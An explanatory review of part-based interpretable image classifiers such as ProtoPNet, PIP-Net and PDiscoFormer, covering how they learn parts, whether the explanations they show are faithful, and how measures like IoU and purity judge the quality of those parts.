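# Interpretable part-based representations in deep networks: whether learned parts are faithful and how to measure their quality

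## How part-based image classifiers work

A part-based image classifier is a neural network that learns to treat certain image regions as parts, uses them to classify the image, and shows them as the explanation of its decision. Researchers have built most of these networks for fine-grained classification, which means telling apart classes that differ only in detail, such as bird species or car models. The training images are usually labeled only with a class name, so the network has to learn the parts without anyone having marked a beak or a wing.

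Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, an ordinary classifier returns a species name and a probability. A part-based classifier also returns a list of matches. It might match the region around the bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in one training photograph, and the region across its wing to a wing in another. It adds up these similarities to get the class score. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the way ornithologists and physicians explain a difficult identification. An explanation of the form "this is class X because this part looks like that one" claims both that the two regions match in a way a person would recognise and that the match produced the score. The paper relies mostly on the second claim. In its network, the similarity scores are the only input to the final layer, whereas an explanation fitted to a network after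 training may describe a calculation the network never performed.

Another argument for parts is that they can help users recognize unreliable results. The usual alternative is a saliency map, a single heat map of the pixels that mattered most. If the heat map covers the bird and the answer is still wrong, the user learns very little. Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) point out in *PDiscoNet* that with several parts, a user can notice that the region which normally covers the head has landed on the feet, and so distrust the result.

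Recognition by parts is much older than deep learning. In the early 1970s, computer-vision researchers described an object such as a face as a set of rigid pieces joined by springs. Their program looked for the placement that matched every piece to the picture while stretching the springs as little as possible. In psychology, Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people recognise objects by dividing them into simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, of at most 36 kinds. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, cites this theory as the model for its classifier. In the spring models, people chose the pieces, and the match depended partly on how the pieces were arranged. The networks described below learn their parts, and their class scores depend on which parts are present, not on where the parts lie relative to each other.

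### Features, receptive fields and self-attention

All of these classifiers begin with a backbone, a large and usually pretrained network that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per location. Chen and colleagues feed in images of 224 by 224 pixels and get back a 7 by 7 grid of 49 vectors, each a few hundred numbers long. Each vector corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but it may also reflect pixels outside that square.

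The receptive field of a feature vector is the set of input pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional network, this field grows with depth. One 3×3 convolution has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, a second stacked on it increases the width to 5, and a third to 7. Each time the network halves the resolution of its grid, later layers widen the field twice as fast. After a few dozen layers, it usually spans most or all of a 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of the field tend to have the most influence, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

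Vision transformers can combine information from distant parts of an image in earlier layers than convolutional networks can. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, and represents each with a feature vector called a patch token. Self-attention then combines information across tokens. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all tokens in the image and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of all the values to the token. A token above the beak can therefore contain information about the tail after a single layer, and commonly used models have a dozen layers or more.

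Leakage occurs when information from elsewhere in the image enters a part's features. The receptive field shows only that leakage is possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in a given network, and how much.

### Class labels, part labels and the datasets

All the networks described here train on class labels. Researchers use parts that people have marked in a dataset only afterwards, to compare them with what the network has learned. The networks still depend on human help in other ways, since most of the backbones are pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the designers build in assumptions about what a part is like.

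CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB, is the standard dataset for testing these classifiers. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, and nearly every photograph shows a single bird. Annotators drew a bounding box around each bird and marked up to 15 body parts, with one keypoint for each visible part. A keypoint marks the centre of a part, such as a wing, but not its outline.

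PartImageNet contains 158 ImageNet classes in 11 groups, such as birds, snakes and aeroplanes, with a mask outlining each object part. *PDiscoFormer*, by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, lists two to five kinds of part for each group, 41 in all. PartImageNet is harder than CUB for a network with a fixed set of parts, because a snake and an aeroplane have no parts in common. Some test images also contain several objects, although the class label refers to only one.

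CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" or "black hair", and five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth). To test part location, researchers use a smaller split in which the faces are not centred: 45,609 images for training, 5,379 for fitting a landmark predictor and 283 for testing. Huang and Li's *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* trains a network to recognise attributes, while van der Klis and colleagues train theirs to identify the person. A facial part such as the mouth is useful for different reasons in the two tasks, which matters when comparing the papers' CelebA results.

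### ProtoPNet: comparing patches with stored examples

Chen and colleagues called their network ProtoPNet, for prototypical part network, and most later part-prototype networks modify it. Each prototype is a learned vector of the same length as the backbone's feature vectors. On CUB, ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total.

To classify a photograph, the network first computes the grid of 49 feature vectors. It then measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 vectors, and converts distance into similarity:

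similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one. For each prototype, the network takes the largest of the 49 similarities as the score for the image and discards its location. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and a softmax turns these sums into probabilities.

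An example with two classes and three prototypes shows the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues report that in one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype for the head of Brewer's sparrow, a close relative, scored 1.447. With ε at 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The third prototype, invented for this example, is the wing of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its squared distance is 0.1, which gives a similarity of 2.397.

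| Prototype | Score in the photograph | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, clay-coloured sparrow | 3.954 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wing, clay-coloured sparrow | 2.397 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Head, Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | −0.5 | 1 |

The clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.954 + 2.397 − 0.724, or about 5.63. Brewer's sparrow gets 1.447 − 1.977 − 1.199, or about −1.73. A person inspecting the decision can follow every step and see that the head contributed more than the wing.

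The table shows the weights at the start of training. In the first of three training stages, the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, while training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. A cluster cost pulls at least one patch of every training image towards at least one prototype of the image's own class, and a separation cost pushes all the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Neither term depends on which body part a patch shows, so the cluster cost can be low even if the same prototype is close to the head in one photograph and a patch of belly in another.

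Before the second stage, projection, a prototype is a point in feature space that corresponds to no actual image. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector of a patch from any training image of the same class, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. With about 30 training photographs per species and 49 vectors in each, there are roughly 1,500 candidates for each prototype. To draw the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its 7×7 grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values, which serves as the "that" in "this looks like that".

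Projection changes the network after it has learned to classify, so it might spoil the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot spoil a prediction if every prototype moves only a little and the winning class leads by a sufficient margin. The required margin is twice m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, depends on how far the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 13.9, which is large for a network in which a head match scores 4 to 6.5. The theorem explains why projection tends to be harmless, but its guarantee probably covers few individual images, so the measured accuracy after projection is better evidence.

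The third stage trains only the weights of the final layer, keeping the backbone and the prototypes fixed. A penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, which removes most reasoning of the form "it is a clay-coloured sparrow because it lacks the head of a Brewer's sparrow". In the example above, setting those weights to zero gives totals of 6.35 and 1.45 and lowers the probability of the right answer only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

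ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy on cropped CUB photographs, depending on the backbone. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same backbone without prototypes, and it was higher with the two VGG backbones. The loss used only class labels, but the photographs were cropped using human-annotated bounding boxes, which gave the network the bird's rough location. On uncropped photographs, the three networks that Chen and colleagues report reached between 72.7% and 75.7%, four to six points below their cropped counterparts.

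Some prototypes represent background, such as branches or sky. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to these prototypes usually come from a mixture of classes, so the prototypes can be pruned automatically.

### PIP-Net: learning patches before classes

Nauta and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet and its successors rest on a faulty assumption, that images of one class share the same prototypes. They illustrate the problem with clip art of two children who are happy whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. A person would want separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But a network trained only to separate happy pictures from sad ones can classify them perfectly with one prototype that lies close to both suns and dogs, and that prototype has no single meaning.

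PIP-Net first learns its prototypes from images without class labels, then links them to classes. Each prototype is an output channel of the backbone, with no separately stored vector. At each location, a softmax across the channels turns the features into shares that sum to one. A share of 0.9 in channel 17 means that the patch belongs almost wholly to prototype 17. Nauta and colleagues also changed the last layers of the backbone to give a finer grid than ProtoPNet's, with 26×26 or 28×28 locations instead of 7×7.

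Pretraining takes two randomly altered versions of the same image, with changes a person would consider harmless, and compares them patch by patch. The alignment loss is the negative logarithm of the dot product of the two versions' prototype shares, averaged over all patches. If both versions of a patch give 0.9 to prototype A and 0.1 to prototype B, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is about 0.2. If both spread their shares evenly over 768 prototypes, the dot product is 1/768 and the loss is about 6.6. The loss is therefore lowest when both versions of each patch give their full share to the same prototype.

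On its own, this loss can be minimized by assigning every patch of every image to prototype 1, which is useless. A second term, the tanh loss, prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training images. It sums a prototype's presence over the batch, applies tanh, which levels off near one, and takes the negative logarithm. A prototype that is fully present in one image adds 0.27 to the loss, and one fully present in three images adds 0.005, while an absent prototype adds a large amount. Because tanh levels off so early, the term does not penalize a pattern such as sky for being common.

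In this pretraining, the alignment loss compares an image only with an altered copy of itself. No term requires a gull's beak and a sparrow's beak to share a prototype. If they do share one, it is because the backbone already gives them similar features or because the number of prototypes is limited.

For each prototype, the network takes the highest share found anywhere in the image as its presence score, between 0 and 1. The classifier then scores each class by multiplying these presence scores by the class's non-negative weights and adding the results. For example, if an image has presence scores of 0.9 for prototype 1 and 0.8 for prototype 5, a class that gives them weights of 2 and 1 scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Nauta and colleagues describe this as a scoring sheet. An image that contains none of the prototypes scores near zero for every class, so the network can abstain. They trained a PIP-Net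 on cats and dogs and set its threshold to accept 95% of pet images; it then accepted 0.9% of car images and 12.9% of bird images. Because the presence score is a maximum, it doesn't reflect how many times a part appears, so two wheels and four wheels give the same score.

Most weights in the sheet end up at zero. During training, the network passes each class score s through log(s² + 1) before the softmax, which reduces the benefit of large scores and encourages the network to drop irrelevant prototypes. On CUB, with a ConvNeXt backbone (a recent convolutional design), 99.3% of the weights were zero. The model kept about 495 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and reached 84.3% accuracy. An average prediction used ten prototypes, four of them for the winning class.

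PIP-Net pretrains its prototypes without labels for 10 epochs (passes through the training images). The whole network then trains together for another 60 epochs, with the classification loss added to the alignment and tanh losses. Nauta and colleagues write that the classification loss mainly affects the scoring sheet's weights but also fine-tunes the prototypes, so the labels influence the finished prototypes too.

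### Part discovery: dividing the object into a few regions

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net search for matching patches and leave most of the image unexplained. Part discovery networks instead assign every location in the image to one of K parts, which all classes share. On CUB, K is typically between 4 and 16, few enough for a person to look at each part in a dozen photographs and name it.

Huang and Li set out the basic scheme. Their network learns a dictionary with one vector per part and compares the feature vector at each image location with every entry. A softmax over the negative squared distances gives the location's share in each part. For example, squared distances of 1, 3 and 5 from three entries give shares of 87%, 12% and 2%, leaving out the scaling factor that the network learns for each part. The shares for one part across the image form its part map. The network then pools (averages)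 the features under each part map into one vector per part. Another small network weights each part by importance, and a linear classifier works on the weighted sum.

Class labels alone do little to make these regions resemble parts, so Huang and Li add an assumption about how often each part should occur. They measure how strongly a part appears in each image of a batch, and penalise the difference between the distribution of those values and a U-shaped one, under which the part is either clearly present or clearly absent. For birds and faces, they set the distribution so that nearly every part is present in nearly every image. When they left the assumption out on CelebA, the error in locating facial landmarks from the part maps rose from 8.4% to 12.3% of the distance between the eyes, while accuracy in classifying attributes fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%. Someone looking only at accuracy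 would not have noticed that the parts were worse.

Huang and Li's method assigns every image location to parts, including locations in the background. When van der Klis and colleagues applied it to CUB with 16 parts, the examples they show had only two or three parts in real use, and most of the others were spread over the background at low weight.

PDiscoNet, their own network, adds a vector for the background, so K parts require K + 1 vectors. It computes the shares as above, pools the features under each part map, and discards the background. The same linear classifier then scores each part's vector, and the network averages the K sets of class scores. An explanation can therefore include each part's contribution to each class. Because the shared classifier receives no information about which part a vector came from, it could push all parts towards the same features. To prevent this,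 the network multiplies each part's vector by learned factors specific to that part before classification.

A classifier may be able to identify a bird's species from its head alone, in which case training does not push it to make the other parts informative. PDiscoNet counters this with part dropout, which deletes whole parts at random during training. When van der Klis and colleagues raised the share of deleted parts from 10% to 90%, using 8 parts on CUB, agreement with the annotated parts rose from 22.8% to 34.6% on the adjusted Rand index, while accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.3%. The index compares two groupings of the same points and gives 100% for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. At 90%, the model often has to identify the bird from a single part. This probably rewards part vectors that also carry information from the rest of the bird, although van der Klis and colleagues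 do not test for it.

Aniraj and colleagues kept most of this architecture for PDiscoFormer but replaced the convolutional backbone with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels, whose patch tokens replace the feature grid. The main change is to the training assumption about the shape of a part. PDiscoNet has a concentration loss that penalises the spatial variance of each part map, which favours one compact blob. PDiscoFormer instead uses a total variation loss, which penalises change between neighbouring patches and so, in effect, penalises the length of a part's border.

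On a grid of patches, total variation penalises the length of a part's border, while concentration penalises its spatial variance. Nine patches in a 3×3 block have a border of 12 patch sides and a variance of 1.3. Nine patches in a row, as a snake might occupy, have a border of 20 and a variance of 6.7. Total variation therefore penalises the snake less than twice as much as the block, and concentration penalises it five times as much. Two 3×3 flowers with centres 20 patches apart have twice the border of one flower but 76 times the variance. Nine isolated patches have a border of 36, so total variation still discourages parts made of scattered patches.

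Such a loose assumption about shape needs support from other losses. The table lists the losses that PDiscoFormer uses to learn its parts. It also gives the results that Aniraj and colleagues obtained on CUB with 16 parts when they removed one loss at a time.

| Loss removed | What the loss penalises | Agreement with annotated parts (adjusted Rand index) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | | 55.8% | 88.7% |
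| Orthogonality | two parts with similar feature vectors | 50.9% | 88.6% |
| Equivariance | part maps that fail to move along when the image shifts, turns or changes size | 30.6% | 83.7% |
| Presence, parts | a part that occurs nowhere in a batch | 34.3% | 89.0% |
| Presence, background | an image without background, above all near its borders | 43.1% | 83.6% |
| Entropy | a patch that divides itself among several parts | 45.7% | 88.2% |
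| Total variation | long borders and scattered fragments | 51.8% | 80.2% |

The orthogonality loss adds the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of every pair of parts, so that parts differ in content as well as location. The equivariance loss is the term closest to an everyday notion of a part. The network processes a photograph and a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy, the copy's part maps are moved back into position, and the loss penalizes any mismatch. Removing it harms the parts most on CUB. The entropy loss is zero for a patch that belongs wholly to one part and largest for a patch split evenly among parts. During training, PDiscoFormer also adds random noise to the assignment scores (Gumbel-Softmax), which likewise pushes each patch toward a single part.

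These figures have no spread over repeated runs, so small differences deserve little weight. The large differences show that the losses matter more on some datasets than on others. Removing the total variation loss hardly changed the agreement on CUB, where most parts are compact anyway, but cut it from 59.3% to 25.4% on PartImageNet. Removing the presence loss for parts lowered the agreement by more than 21 points without making classification worse, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

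In the three part-discovery networks, class labels train the network to find parts that distinguish classes. The designers' assumptions determine nearly everything else about the parts, such as how many there are, how often they occur and what shapes they may take. DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, also contributes a good deal. Aniraj and colleagues report that their losses need a pretrained vision transformer to be fully effective and help a conventional convolutional backbone less.

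They also claim, with good reason, that the noise and the entropy loss reduce leakage. A patch assigned half to the wing and half to the background adds its features to both averages, and a clear assignment prevents this. But the backbone has already processed the whole photograph, so the features under the wing's map can contain information from elsewhere in it, and a sharper map does not remove that information. Van der Klis and colleagues concede that, because modern networks have large receptive fields, masking PDiscoNet's features does not guarantee that only the region underneath influenced them. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net have the same problem, because their patches are also feature vectors from a backbone that ran on the full image.

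## What would make a learned part meaningful

Suppose a part-based classifier labels a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow and outlines the beak. Someone who concludes that "the network uses the beak" could mean any of six things:

- The outlined region is a part that people recognise.
- The same learned part lands on the beak in every photograph.
- The network's other parts cover something other than the beak.
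- The evidence credited to the beak comes from the beak's own pixels.
- The beak affects the decision.
- A person can use the explanation, for example to predict the network's answer or to notice a mistake.

A network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, so a good result on one test is weak evidence for the rest.

### How the claims come apart

A learned part can lack a consistent meaning even when the region it matches in each photograph is easy to recognise. For example, a prototype might match the beak of one sparrow and the foot of the next. Anyone can name both regions, so someone who looks at only one photograph will see nothing wrong. Other prototypes are uninterpretable even in a single image, and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) excludes any that cover a large area without representing a concept people can understand.

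A learned part could land on the beak every time while its features encode the whole bird. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. If beak colour and leg colour usually go together in the training photographs, a network may store information about one in the features of the other. In tests with DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 backbone, features taken from the head predicted the wing's attributes almost as well as features taken from the wing itself. Even when a part is correctly located on the beak, then, a user may be wrong to conclude that the beak's colour determined the prediction.

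Learned parts can also duplicate one another. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows a bird on which three of the four most active prototypes overlap near the wing, while none covers the legs or tail. Because these networks add up the prototypes' similarity scores, a user would see three reasons where there is arguably only one. Prototypes that don't overlap can still miss the bird entirely, for example if they fall on a branch, a leaf, the sky and some water. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure both how much the prototypes overlap and how much of the object they cover.

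A network could also cut out the tail, process it alone, and score it for every species. Any evidence it attributes to the tail then comes only from the tail. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) calls such an attribution region-faithful. But if the tail adds 2 points to the score of every species, it does not affect the decision, because the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores.

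A region can also drive a network's decision without being a part of the object that people would recognise. A network might classify a bird as a gull only when there is water behind it. Erasing the water would change the answer, but people would not accept water as part of a gull. The score beside a part does not reliably show what would happen without that part, either. In one example from Tomczyk and colleagues, a classifier still assigned a part 99% of its original evidence after they painted over it with a uniform colour.

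Finally, an explanation can be useful and still be false. If a network shows a picture of a puffin's bill whenever it identifies a puffin, a birdwatcher will predict its answers well, even if the network relies on the cliff in the background. An accurate explanation may also be useless if it lists 2,000 prototypes.

### The Co-12 properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) classifies evaluations under 12 properties that a good explanation of any kind should have. It reviews more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five tested the method with users.

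*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) applies the list to part-prototype networks. The last column of the table matches each property with the nearest of the six claims. The paper does not make this comparison, and some matches are loose.

| Property | What it covers | In a part-prototype network | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
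| Correctness | how faithful the explanation is to the network | scoring is correct by design; pictures of prototypes need testing | evidence comes from the region; region affects the decision |
| Completeness | how much of the network's behaviour the explanation describes | prototypes determine the output; whether people can predict it needs testing | a person can use it |
| Consistency | whether identical inputs get identical explanations | retraining with another random seed may change the prototypes | none |
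| Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations | prototypes should survive slight changes to the photograph | same part in every image |
| Contrastivity | how well the explanation separates one outcome from another | a beak prototype and a tail prototype should match in different places | different parts cover different things |
| Covariate complexity | how hard the elements of the explanation are to understand | each prototype should match one concept | recognisable part; same part in every image |
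| Compactness | the size of the explanation | few prototypes and no duplicates | different parts cover different things; a person can use it |
| Composition | how the explanation is presented | one patch or several per prototype; a weighted sum or a decision tree | a person can use it |
| Confidence | whether the explanation includes accurate probabilities | certainty about the class and about each match | a person can use it |
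| Context | relevance to the user's needs | studies with the intended users | a person can use it |
| Coherence | agreement with what the user already knows | overlap with annotated parts; users' own ratings | recognisable part |
| Controllability | whether the user can change the explanation | switching off an unwanted prototype | a person can use it |

"Consistency" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In work on part quality, a prototype is usually called consistent if it repeatedly lands on the same annotated part in test images of its class, the definition given in *OPAL* (2026). Under Co-12, a prototype is consistent if it makes the same matches on every run, even if it matches a beak in one photograph and a foot in the next.

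Newer work gives most reason to doubt the framework's treatment of correctness. Nauta and Seifert treat a part-prototype network's explanation as identical to the network itself, because the network scores classes from the similarities it displays. They therefore regard its reasoning as correct by design, except for the step that turns a feature vector into a picture. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that this step can fail badly in ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. When they drew the prototypes as ProtoPNet does, 35% missed the bird entirely, compared with 0.5% when they traced each similarity score back through the network to the pixels.

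Tomczyk and colleagues point out that an exact sum proves little, because the terms of any linear final layer add up exactly to the class score. Whether e = f holds depends on what counts as the explanation. The statement "Prototype 17 scored 3.9 and has a weight of 1" is correct by design, but "This beak looks like that beak" could be false because leakage is possible. Better pictures would not solve this problem, because if the whole bird contributed to the feature vector, an accurate picture of the evidence would show the whole bird, and the network would no longer seem to be comparing beaks.

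The framework also leaves room for disagreement about where a test belongs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) implements 22 measures under five of the properties. One test adds noise outside the highlighted region and records whether the prototype's similarity score changes. The paper classes this test under completeness, whereas Nauta and Seifert treat checks on the pictures as a matter of correctness. What the tests did is therefore a better basis for comparing two evaluations than the names of the properties. None of the 22 measures involves people, so good scores on all of them would not show whether a network's explanations are usable.

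Studies that ask people whether a patch looks distinctive for a species have a different limitation. Nauta and Seifert stress that the answers show only whether the patch fits the participants' expectations, and are no evidence that the network reasoned that way. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues, in which people tended to believe a prediction was correct just because it came with an explanation.

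### Whether a part needs a human name

A learned part that matches none of the annotated parts may be a jumble, or it may be something the annotators did not mark. Nauta and Seifert note that a meaningful prototype may represent a colour, a texture or a shape. CUB's 15 keypoints, for example, do not include the pale stripe above the eye that birdwatchers use to tell sparrows apart. Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a part has no human counterpart at all.

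*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes the fullest case for looking beyond human concepts. It starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Its best evidence is a study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and taught them to four top grandmasters who had not known them. So people may be able to learn a concept that is new to them and is part of how a machine plays.

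Hewitt and colleagues also argue that familiar names encourage confirmation bias. When OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. Their paper is mainly about language models, but the argument also applies to bird parts. Labeling a part "beak" when its features encode the whole animal is the same mistake, and the label makes the mistake harder to notice.

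*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns 1,024 concepts on a frozen DINOv2 backbone, without class labels, part annotations or text. It assigns each patch to exactly one concept and uses at most 16 concepts per image. In one test, the method receives a region showing one part and has to find the same part in other images, including images of other kinds of object. On most measures it did better than other methods trained without labels. This is good evidence that a network can find parts without being given their names, but weaker evidence that it can find parts with no human counterpart, because the test takes its parts from the annotations in PartImageNet and CUB and so would not count a useful part that no annotator had marked.

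*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) holds that a representation is understandable only insofar as the person receiving it can understand it. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which means nothing to most patients. The paper therefore defines interpretability by how well the machine's concepts align with a particular person's vocabulary. On this view, a prototype can be regular and decisive and still explain nothing to a user who cannot tell what it responds to.

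The view that parts must match human concepts gives less support to the usual benchmarks than one might expect. Marconato and colleagues observe that annotations from an existing dataset may not capture the concepts that matter to a given expert, and that agreement with annotations cannot reveal leakage. A high score against CUB's keypoints therefore does not establish that a particular birdwatcher will understand the parts, or that the evidence comes from the outlined region.

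The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because people can learn new concepts. Most beginners have no word for the area between a bird's eye and its bill (the lores), but they can learn to recognise it from a few photographs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person understands a machine's concept by asking them to predict its value on new examples. For image patches, Nauta and Seifert recommend a similar test called intruder detection. Participants see several patches that match one prototype and one that does not, and have to find the odd one out. They do not need a name for what the others share.

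An experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, which Nauta and Seifert describe, suggests that recognising a concept and naming it are different abilities. Participants found the intruder in groups of image segments 97% to 99% of the time. But when asked to describe a group in one word, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the intruder task was too easy, so the gap may be smaller with harder examples.

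It seems reasonable to require that the intended users can learn to recognise a part from examples, but not that the part has a name. Names matter more for some uses than others. A developer checking whether a network relies on the background can look at where the part falls, while a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a patient probably needs a word for it. Even when users can recognise and name a part, the network's evidence for it may come from elsewhere in the image.

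### Choosing a test

The choice of test often depends on the available data. Few datasets have part annotations, but researchers can still check without them whether parts overlap, whether each part's evidence comes from its own region, and whether removing parts changes the decision. Annotations are most useful for checking where parts are located.

Synthetic images let researchers check a learned part against known facts without relying on annotators' judgement. FunnyBirds, which *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses, contains 50 classes of artificial bird built from 26 parts, each with an exact definition and mask. But the parts are much more clearly separated than those of real birds, so a network that does well on FunnyBirds may do worse on photographs.

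| Claim | Kind of test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The region is a part people recognise | compare it with annotated parts, or ask people to judge it | keypoints or part masks; otherwise participants |
| It is the same part in every image | check which annotated part it lands on across images and after slight disturbances, or use intruder detection | keypoints or part masks; otherwise participants |
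| Different learned parts cover different things | measure how much their regions overlap, and how much of the object they cover | test images for overlap; object outlines for coverage |
| The evidence comes from that region | process the region alone, or remove everything else, and see whether the credited evidence changes | test images, without part annotations |
| The region affects the decision | remove it and compare the change in the class score with the contribution the explanation gives | test images; synthetic images with removable parts where the true importance must be known |
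| A person can use the explanation | ask people to predict the network's answer or spot its errors | participants, preferably the intended users |

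## Comparing learned parts with annotated parts

The most direct way to test whether a learned part is a beak is to check whether it falls on the beaks that annotators have marked. All the measures in this section use some version of this check. They use only the locations of parts, so they cannot detect leakage. Each measure also gives good scores to some parts that a person would reject.

### Overlap between two regions

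Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, such as a learned part and an annotated mask. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a beak covers 20 cells of a grid. A learned part that covers those 20 cells and 10 others has an IoU of 20/30, or 0.67. One that covers the whole head, 100 cells including the beak, has an IoU of 0.2.

An early score for learned parts builds on IoU. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each filter (one output channel of a convolutional layer) to respond to a single part of one kind of animal, without part annotations. They computed a filter's part interpretability in four steps:

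1. Collect the filter's activations at every location in every test image, and keep the top 0.5%.
2. Enlarge the kept locations to the size of the image, which gives one region per image.
3. Compute the IoU of this region with each annotated part, and count a match if it is above 0.2.
4. For each annotated part, find the share of images showing that part in which the filter matched it. The highest share is the filter's score.

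On photographs of six kinds of animal with outlined body parts, the average score was 0.495 for an ordinary VGG-16 network and 0.770 for the modified one. The threshold of 0.2 is stricter than the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues used in the original version, but it is still lenient, because a region almost five times as large as the part inside it counts as a match. The average also does not penalise duplicates. A hundred head filters can score as well as a set that covers the whole animal, and when Zhang and colleagues visualised their filters, most represented animals' heads.

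For datasets that mark only points, the same paper uses location instability. The paper measures the distance between the place where a filter responds most strongly and an annotated landmark, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of that distance across images, averaged over landmarks and filters. For example, if the distances from the head in three images are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, the instability is 0.016. On CUB, with the head, back and tail as landmarks, it was 0.137 for the ordinary VGG-16 and 0.076 for the modified one, or 43 and 24 pixels in a square image 224 pixels wide.

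A filter can have low instability without having found a part. The measure uses distance but ignores direction, so a filter that responds above the head in one photograph and equally far below it in the next looks perfectly steady relative to the head. Zhang and colleagues also cropped the images to the animal's bounding box, so even a filter that always responded at the centre would probably have fairly steady distances to the annotated parts. Conversely, a filter that correctly follows the wingtip will look unstable if only some birds have their wings spread.

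Recent work on PartImageNet uses mean IoU. Pardyl and colleagues assign each pixel to its strongest learned part, then pair learned parts with annotated parts, one to one, so that the total overlap is as large as possible. They average the IoU over the pairs in each image, and then over images. Because they redo the pairing for every image, a learned part can match the head in one photograph and the tail in the next without lowering the score. Unpaired annotated parts don't lower it either. Other papers compute mean IoU over a whole dataset with fixed labels, which is a different and usually harder test.

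### Purity

Nauta and colleagues judged PIP-Net's prototypes by purity, which looks only at the place where a prototype matches best. Pardyl and colleagues apply it to CUB as follows. For each learned part, they take up to ten test images in which it is most strongly active and centre a window of 32 by 32 pixels on the strongest location. For each annotated part, they then compute

hits / images in which the annotated part is visible,

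where a hit is an image whose window contains the part's keypoint. The learned part's purity is the highest of these fractions. If the beak is visible in all ten images and inside the window in eight, and no other keypoint does better, the purity is 80%. The network's score is the average over its learned parts, which was 54.5% for DisParQ.

The window is one-seventh of the image's width. It may contain only one keypoint when the bird fills the photograph, but when the bird is distant it can contain most of the head, where CUB has keypoints for the beak, forehead, crown, eyes and throat. A prototype that alternates between beak and eye can then score 100% because the forehead is always in the window. A larger window makes this more likely, so the window's size has to stay proportional to the image's. Pardyl and colleagues used a 74-pixel window for PDiscoFormer, which takes images 518 pixels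 wide.

The choice of images matters at least as much. A learned part may be active in hundreds of CUB's test photographs, but purity is calculated from only its ten strongest matches. These are likely to be its clearest, so purity gives little information about the weaker matches that also contribute to predictions. The score can also mislead because it counts only images in which the annotated part is visible. If the legs are hidden in nine of the ten images and the window happens to contain a leg in the tenth, the score for legs is one out of one, and the learned part has a purity of 100%.

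Anything outside the window also has no effect on purity. This matters little for a prototype, which is a single patch, but a part map may cover half the bird. If a map has the same value throughout its region, the window is placed near the middle, and the rest of the region doesn't count towards the score.

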